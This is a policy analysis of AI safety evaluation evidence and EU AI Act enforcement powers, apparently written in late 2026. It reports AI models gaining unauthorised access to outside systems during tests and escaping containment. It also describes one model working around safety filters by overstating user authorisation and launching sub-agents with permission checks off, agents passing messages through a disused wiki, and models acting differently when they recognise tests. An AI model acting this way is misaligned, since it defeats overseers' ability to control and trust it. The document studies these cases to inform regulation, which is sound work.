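Researchers check both what a model writes and its internal activity for signs that it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per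 cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

These percentages do not show how much worse the models would have behaved if they had thought the situations were real. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this, and for unclear wording about how common the problem was. The criticism is fair, because the size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators will see a rate of 1 per cent. If it comes to recognise 95 per cent of them, the rate they see will fall tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, even though the model behaves no better in situations it believes are real.

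Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models in all these tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence about ordinary use, but they show that an evaluation can itself cause harm. Developers should report such failures along with the scores.

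### Evidence about alignment

One success in a capability test is enough to show that a model can do something. To show that a model is aligned, evaluators would have to show that it will not cause serious harm of its own accord, even in situations they never tested. Developers rely on several kinds of evidence for this, and each supports a narrower claim than that.

Behavioural tests place a model in simulated situations and record what it does. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. This result supports a comparison between the models in those situations, but it does not establish how any of them would behave with more power or in situations the designers did not anticipate.

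Interpretability research can reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its output does not mention it, so it can cast doubt on a reassuring behavioural result. It is less useful for proving that a model is safe, because researchers who find no harmful goal may have tools that cannot detect one.

Auditors examine a model's training for signs that it learned to cheat, for example by exploiting a badly designed task or guessing what the grader wanted. An audit can show that training rewarded bad behaviour, which is a reason to look for that behaviour elsewhere. But a clean audit does not show what the model learned from millions of other examples.

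Monitoring internal use has the advantage of covering real work. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it also started other AI agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, an evaluator running 1,000 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Monitoring can find such behaviour more easily because it covers so many responses, but it misses anything the model successfully hides.

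Since none of this evidence is sufficient alone, developers combine it in an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. According to the report, the argument could fail if models are better at hiding their actions or recognising tests than Anthropic believes, or if their behaviour changes suddenly as they become more capable.

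This is a sensible way to present uncertain evidence, because a regulator can challenge each claim separately. But there is no accepted rule for deciding when the claims are sufficient together. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Another company with the same evidence could have left the rating unchanged.

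### When tests run out

Some tests become useless because models do too well on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their opinions were relevant because they used the model every day, but 16 of the developer's own employees are a weak basis for a decision about catastrophic risk. By September, Anthropic had stopped using several of these tests because recent models had passed the best human scores.

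In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds ultimately rest on "vibes". The company collects a lot of data without stating what biology result would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good but disputes the one on automated research. Anthropic's threshold is AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

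Anthropic publishes more than the Code requires it to, so outsiders can find these weaknesses. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for Mythos Preview. It said the errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. A regulator should not treat a developer that reports no errors as safer. If disclosure brings only criticism, companies will have a reason to disclose less.

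### Progress on common methods

In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise by the international network of institutes covered ten languages, including Swahili, which should make shared evidence more useful outside the English-speaking world. Both exercises used models that anyone could download, but joint tests of a closed model would require the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

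European standards could eventually give developers of general-purpose models a fixed method to follow as an alternative to the Code. Until then, the Code covers these models, because the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have so far concentrated on high-risk AI systems such as hiring software.

MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre has also published six studies, offering methods and benchmarks that could shape how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The studies do not bind developers, but they could make the phrase "state of the art" in Article 55 easier to enforce, because an official could ask why a company had ignored a published method.

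### Whether to demand imperfect evidence now

The best argument for acting before the methods are settled is that regulators need the evidence to improve those methods. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from process rules, such as duties to test and document. They argue that uncertainty about the risks is a reason to adopt process rules. A government that waits for proof of danger may never get it, since the companies hold much of the information and can choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

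EU chemicals law before REACH had the same flaw of waiting for proof. Even an unreliable test can be useful if a regulator sees its results for several models and can compare them with later incidents.

The main objection is that companies will do only what the form requires. REACH offers some support for this, since companies still choose standard tests on live fish partly because they know regulators will accept them. AI tests go out of date much faster than chemical tests. Anthropic plans to drop a test that scores a model's designs for viral DNA, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work. If a law had named that test, Anthropic would have to keep running it and could cite a good result as proof of compliance. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability.

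The Code tries to avoid this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods and some open-ended testing instead of particular tests, but developers and officials can disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, especially while so few people are qualified to judge. A better compromise would be to fix what developers must report and let the tests change. Every report could state which version the testers used, how many attempts they made, what tools and computing power the model had, and how often it seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic could then replace its DNA test with a better one, and the AI Office could still tell whether a lower score came from a safer model or from weaker testing.

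## How the European Commission obtains and checks AI safety evidence

A standard report is useful only if the European Commission's AI Office can make developers fill it in and can tell when an answer is wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand evidence from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions, but there were no public reports that it had used its stronger powers.

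### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a first tool of choice. The AI Office had held such talks since August 2025 and planned to continue them, keeping its formal powers for cases the talks did not resolve. Four articles of the AI Act set out those powers:

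| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | At any time |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or outside experts | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | When necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, after an evaluation raises serious concern |
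| 101 | Fine the developer | After sending its preliminary findings and hearing the developer's response |

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the Singaporean company barely tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and asks for the test records. Under *Article 91* (European Commission), the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the company's reply doesn't provide enough information to settle the question, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate the model when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

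If the evaluation confirms the problem, the Commission can tell the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The company may first offer its own commitments. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare the matter closed. This could put safeguards in place much sooner than a long court case would.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which requires safety evaluations. ECHA can order a company to produce a missing toxicity study, but the Commission has no equally explicit power to order a missing safety test. It can instead run the test itself or fine the developer for breaching Article 55. A test by the Commission would be more trustworthy because the developer would not choose the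 method, but officials or their experts would have to do the work.

### Fines for silence, false answers and refused access

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for every offence, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that:

- breaches its duties under the Act
- does not answer a request for information, or answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
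- refuses access to a model for an evaluation
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an error made despite reasonable care should not lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, that would be 30 per cent of turnover, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

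Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 per cent of turnover for refusing information or access. That figure matches the Act's limit for misleading answers to national authorities, but it does not appear in Article 101. Article 101 sets a single maximum for refusals and other breaches, which is better for obtaining evidence. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion has skipped its safety tests. If it risked a fine of €1.2 billion for the breach but only €400 million for refusing to answer, refusing could be cheaper. Under Article 101 it risks up to €1.2 billion for either, though the Commission must consider the gravity of the offence and might treat a refusal more leniently.

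The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The phrase has a settled meaning in some other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it. To compel an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision, and it can then fine the company for not answering.

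Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request and says the developer "shall supply" the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, but the only fines Article 91 requires the request to mention are those for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer fined for ignoring a first request could therefore argue that the Commission had not warned it that it could be fined for not responding.

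The Commission seems likely to avoid that dispute. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a developer does not respond, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. In practice, it would probably fine only developers that ignored both requests. This procedure is fair, but the delay matters more for AI than for chemicals. Anthropic replaced one of its leading models after ten weeks this autumn, so a developer that ignored the first request might be answering questions about a model that few people still used.

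### What an evaluation can reach

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

To get access to a model, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components it wants and the deadline. It can ask to use the model through a programming interface, as a customer would. It can also ask for the source code, the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The regulation allows the Commission as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more.

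Access to the model has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A programming interface may be enough to find out whether a chatbot refuses to help with a pathogen. Evaluators would probably need to examine the model's internal activity to find out whether it behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to check a copyright policy.

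Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require them to switch off any logging of its testers' activity. This precaution is sensible because the logs would reveal the test questions and the weakness the officials suspected.

Legally, these powers go well beyond an ECHA compliance check and the access that AI developers usually agree to give outside evaluators. But if the model's weights are on a server in Singapore, the Commission still depends on the developer's cooperation.

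The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It may appoint members of its scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list, or hire experts through a public tender. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer during at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object if it thinks an expert is not independent. These are good safeguards, but they could exclude some of the best candidates, because the few people who have tested frontier models have often done so while working with developers.

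A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a developer can't easily escape a fine by stalling.

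In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. Of all its powers, this one comes closest to "no data, no market". But there must be both initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so a missing document alone would rarely be enough.

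### The requests from August to November

The Commission received some safety evidence before it had the power to demand it. According to a report carried by Euronext, officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed them of the summer's security incidents before announcing them publicly. The companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

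The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September, but this must be wrong because Euractiv and MLex had reported on them by 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that not every developer had received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

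According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Signatories of the Code of Practice already send the AI Office a Model Report, so requests to them mostly fill gaps. A request may be the office's only way to get comparable evidence from a developer that has not signed, such as Meta.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data and others that had not answered earlier informal questions. That figure covers only the copyright questions. Virkkunen described the safety questions without saying how many companies received them.

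The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies, covering the three incidents Anthropic had reported in July and one in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

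The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. It wanted to know about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the company had changed its risk assessment and its safety and security practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, 2026). Officials also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a press report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

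Asking for every instance was a good choice because developers decide which events are serious enough to report as incidents. A company that had not disclosed another escape would now have to do so or risk a fine from the Commission for giving an incomplete answer.

### What is known of the answers

Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers. The regulation restricts the release of business secrets and other confidential information that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, so outsiders may never see most of the answers. It is also unclear whether every company replied on time.

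OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, which suggests that a formal request was worth sending. The Office had more questions in November. The earlier answers may have been evasive, or officials may have learned what else to ask, since the scientific panel had contributed new questions after a special meeting on 9 October.

As of early December, there were no public reports of a model evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine under these powers. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it. Four months is also a short time in which to impose a fine. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms in August 2023, but none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

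*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism in early October of both the pace of the Commission's enforcement and the resources behind it. In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market. They have a point about evaluations, because the Commission would have to test a developer's containment to know whether the developer's written answers about it were right.

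### Missing training-data summaries

The training-data summary offers the best chance of measuring how many developers comply, because anyone can check whether it exists. REACH registrations can be checked in the same way, and inspectors found a breach rate of 18 per cent among imported substances in 2024.

No comparable percentage is available for AI. Euractiv reports that many developers have published little or no information about their training data, but it gives no count. The figure of more than 30 companies is not a substitute because it combines developers with no summary and developers that had ignored informal questions, and some may belong to both groups.

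The number of developers that should have published a summary is also unknown, because the EU has no public register of general-purpose models and the duty does not yet apply to older ones. Suppose 20 of the companies had failed to publish a summary that was already due. The breach rate would be 20 per cent if the duty applied to 100 companies, but 50 per cent if it applied to only 40.

The Commission could easily solve much of this problem by publishing a list of the developers it knows about, with a link to each developer's summary. It could then report how many summaries were missing, as REACH inspectors do for registrations, and researchers could check the quality of the rest.

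Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about safety. A developer may withhold details of its training data for fear of copyright lawsuits but be willing to share its cybersecurity tests in confidence. Another might publish a complete training-data summary and run hardly any tests. The missing summaries mainly show that some companies will put off a legal duty even when anyone can see that they have not met it. Safety records are confidential, so neglect is less likely to be noticed.

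### Who reads the answers

In spring 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

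Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in two units, one for frontier risks and the other for regulation and compliance. The Commission expected about 40 more posts to open in the two units during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports an expansion of 38 people. These are probably the same posts. If so, most of the new staff had not arrived when enforcement began.

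The scientific panel has 60 members, most of whom work at universities. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June for two-year terms. As advisers, they cannot replace 60 full-time officials, but they can greatly improve the questions, as they did in November. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports its work on testing and evaluation, and the EU's cybersecurity agency helps with technical questions.

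ECHA is much larger, with roughly 600 staff, but in 2025 it received about 23 registration dossiers for each employee. The AI Office's two units had about two people for each of the 30 or so companies that received the August requests. The comparison is rough because many of ECHA's staff work on other laws, but the AI Office clearly has more time for each company than ECHA has for each dossier.

An AI evaluator's work is also harder than an ECHA scientist's. The scientist can compare a dossier with a list of required studies, while the evaluator often has to decide what would count as adequate evidence and then design a test for it. Suppose ten developers each submit five Model Reports a year, including updates. If each of the 36 people in the evaluation unit works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 person-days, or about 158 for each report, which is ample time to read 200 pages carefully.

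An evaluation occupying six people for three months would take about 330 person-days. Ten such evaluations would take roughly 40 per cent of the unit's time, and its staff must also hold dialogues with developers, write requests and follow up incidents. The unit could therefore read every report and run a few serious evaluations a year, but not test every new frontier model. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November letter, which recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

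Even with more staff, the office would still depend on what developers choose to tell it. The November letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has said it may interview developers' staff during investigations, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report suspected breaches. An engineer could use it to report an incident that the company left out of its answer to the Commission. If the Commission could prove the omission, it could fine the company for a misleading answer without evaluating the model.

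## Models that are built abroad but not sold in the importing market

The European Commission can evaluate a model or restrict its sale only if the AI Act applies to that model, and the Act's duties for a general-purpose model depend on the developer placing that model on the EU market. Every importer-side rule has a similar limit, because its main threat is the loss of sales in the importing market, and a developer that does not sell a model there has no such sales to lose.

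### Chemicals that stay abroad

If the Indian company makes 10,000 tonnes of another solvent and sells all of it in India, REACH does not require a dossier. People in the EU lose little protection as a result, because they are not exposed to a solvent that stays in India. Some long-lived pollutants do travel between countries by air and sea, and governments deal with the worst of them by treaty.

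REACH also has lighter rules for research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares them with the AI Act's. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under ECHA's guidance, "controlled conditions" means measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Registration is required only from one tonne a year, so this definition matters mainly for other parts of the law, such as restrictions.

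A separate exemption covers research aimed at developing a product or process, including work in a pilot plant or at full production scale. Under Article 9 of REACH, for five years a company doing this research does not have to register the substance, but it must notify ECHA and name any customers taking part. If the Rotterdam firm imports three tonnes of a new solvent to try in a pilot plant, ECHA learns who has the solvent and roughly how much, but receives no new toxicity studies.

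An AI model can cause harm in a country where nobody can buy it. It can break into a computer in another country over the internet, and a thief who copies its weights can run it anywhere. Developers tend to use their most capable models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

### Mythos in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers had similar tools. The model mattered to Europe whether or not any European organisation could use it, because a weakness in a widely used program is as dangerous to users in Europe as to those in the United States.

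Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported that by the time commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied, Anthropic had offered the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA access. Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

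Until then, European officials depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate. An offer of access is useful, but the developer can choose which agency receives it and on what terms, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act.

The powers that began in August might not have solved the problem. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can place a model on the market by copying it onto a customer's own computers. A release to one bank in Frankfurt could therefore be enough to bring a model under the Act. If Anthropic had limited Mythos to organisations that used it only in the United States, the Commission would have had a much weaker claim to access.

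### Tests that reached other companies

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

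In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

Unlike a person harmed by a solvent, the organisations affected could be harmed without any contact with a product the developer sold. A hospital in Lyon, for example, could have been attacked by a model that no French customer could buy.

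The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the incidents in the autumn. It is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover research on models they have not yet sold.

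### The argument from the research exclusion

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

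The Act also defines the provider of a general-purpose model as the company that places it on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, explains that under these definitions, a company that never markets a model is arguably not its provider and so has no duty under the Act to evaluate it, secure it or report incidents. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

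This argument is strong for a model that a company builds only for research and never sells, but much weaker for one already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before the model reaches the market. If Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7 in Europe when the model entered another organisation's systems, the company could not easily rely on Article 2(8), even though the incident happened during a test.

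Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, although the Commission might argue that a test becomes a real-world one when the model reaches another company's computers.

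The exclusion could also create a bad incentive. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, earlier research does not excuse a developer from complying once it puts a model on the market. A developer whose model behaves badly in testing could therefore avoid those duties by never selling it. That would protect customers, but the regulator might never see the evidence, just as ECHA does not get a missing study when a company stops selling a chemical.

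### The argument from the model's lifecycle

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from very large amounts of data. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer later makes from that run as the same model.

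Suppose the Singaporean company develops two versions of a model from one large pre-training run. It sells one in Europe as a chatbot and keeps the other for research. Under the guidelines, both versions count as the same model, which is already on the market, so the company would have to assess the risks of the research version too. If the company had instead pre-trained the research model separately and never sold it, that model would not be part of the chatbot's lifecycle under the guidelines.

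The Commission's case against OpenAI may therefore depend on whether the research model came from the same pre-training run as one of OpenAI's products. OpenAI knows the answer, and the Commission can ask for it. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could reject their broad definition of a model.

Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, sometimes before training ends, which gives this view some further support. Early notice would have little purpose if the Act covered no model until it was on sale. But it would still be useful if the duty applied only to models that developers intended to sell in the EU, so it does not show that the Act covers a model nobody plans to release.

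Recital 97 contains another helpful sentence for the Commission. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the next sentence repeats the exception for research. The EU's Court of Justice can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it.

### Models that staff already use

Using a model internally may also count as placing it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the Singaporean company used an unreleased model to run customer support for its European users, it could still have duties for that model.

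Pistillo goes further, arguing that the Act can cover a model once a developer builds it into a tool for its own staff in the EU. Tools developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt. To decide what counts as scientific, Pistillo borrows REACH's distinction between small, controlled experiments and research to develop a product. A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a laboratory would probably be exempt, but one that helps engineers build the company's next product probably would not be.

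Even on this reading, testing before staff start to use the model is arguably exempt. A developer could have no duties while its researchers tested a dangerous model, then acquire them when its Dublin office began using the model to write code. This is odd, because the tests may involve fewer safeguards than ordinary use.

### The developer's other models

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, so the Commission has authority over them whatever the status of their research models. The Commission can ask how they contain models during tests, because the answer helps it judge whether they properly assess and control the risks of the models they sell. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

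This is a good basis for obtaining evidence but a less certain one for imposing a penalty. To fine a developer, the Commission would have to link the escape to a breach of a duty that applied. Restricting its products in Europe would put pressure on the developer but would not stop it from running another risky test in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and was using a different one.

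The Commission already treats some test incidents as reportable under Article 55. According to Soares, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the duty extends. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing, partly because the Act regulates AI as a product.

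The Commission seems to have a good case where the model was already on sale or shared a pre-training run with one that was. Its case is weak for a separate research model that the developer never sold or put to other use. A regulator's power to investigate a serious escape should not depend on how the developer trained the model, so the law needs to change.

### Conditions that cover all of a developer's models

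The EU could require any developer that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe to provide evidence about all its models above the same computing threshold, including those it uses only internally. The developer would list these models, explain who could use them and how it contained them, and report any escapes. A developer could no longer avoid the requirement by keeping one dangerous model off the European market, because the requirement would depend on its European sales as a whole.

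Frontier developers would have a strong reason to comply. In the earlier example, a developer earned €600 million a year by staying in the EU, or €250 million by leaving and using its servers elsewhere. If reporting on all its models doubled the cost of the evidence to €40 million, the developer would still do better to stay unless disclosure also caused more than €310 million a year in other losses. But unreleased models are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the regulator would need to ask for evidence about risk, not for training methods.

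The condition would have to cover affiliated companies, or a developer could move its research to a sister company that sold nothing in Europe. It would also not apply to a laboratory without European sales. The EU would probably have to amend Article 2(8), since the Commission cannot remove a legal exclusion through guidelines.

A smaller change would be to exempt research only under controlled conditions, as REACH does. A company could test a model without meeting the full duties as long as it kept the model isolated from outside systems. If the model escaped, the exemption would end and the company would have to report the incident. This would not affect most research, but the EU would have to define adequate isolation and decide how to treat tests that need internet access.

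### Reports on internal use

American states address internal use more explicitly than the EU does. California's law, for example, requires summaries of the risks from internal use. According to Huxiu, Illinois passed a law on frontier AI in July 2026 that requires yearly audits by outside organisations. The EU receives some similar information through the Code of Practice. Pistillo points out that a Model Report must describe how the developer has used a model to build or oversee other models, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

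Regular reports suit internal models better than pre-launch reports do, because an internal model may never be launched. Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports partly because they reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. The law also needs to set a minimum standard for the assessments, since a company that only has to report the risks it studies has a reason to study fewer.

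Incident reports would still be necessary for urgent events. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Three of the laws' four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator often needs the report to find out whether such deception occurred. Arnold and Llerena would instead make developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt.

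Reports to California are of little use to a regulator in Jakarta unless the state can share them, and Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing. The AI Act is more helpful because Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with the EU. A country with little market power could then learn about models that its citizens cannot buy.

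All these duties depend on the developer noticing the problem. In another case this year, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through a disused German wiki for two months, and outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. AI investigators with similar powers could check a developer's records after an escape, but someone would still have to detect the escape first.

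## Trade law and resistance from home governments

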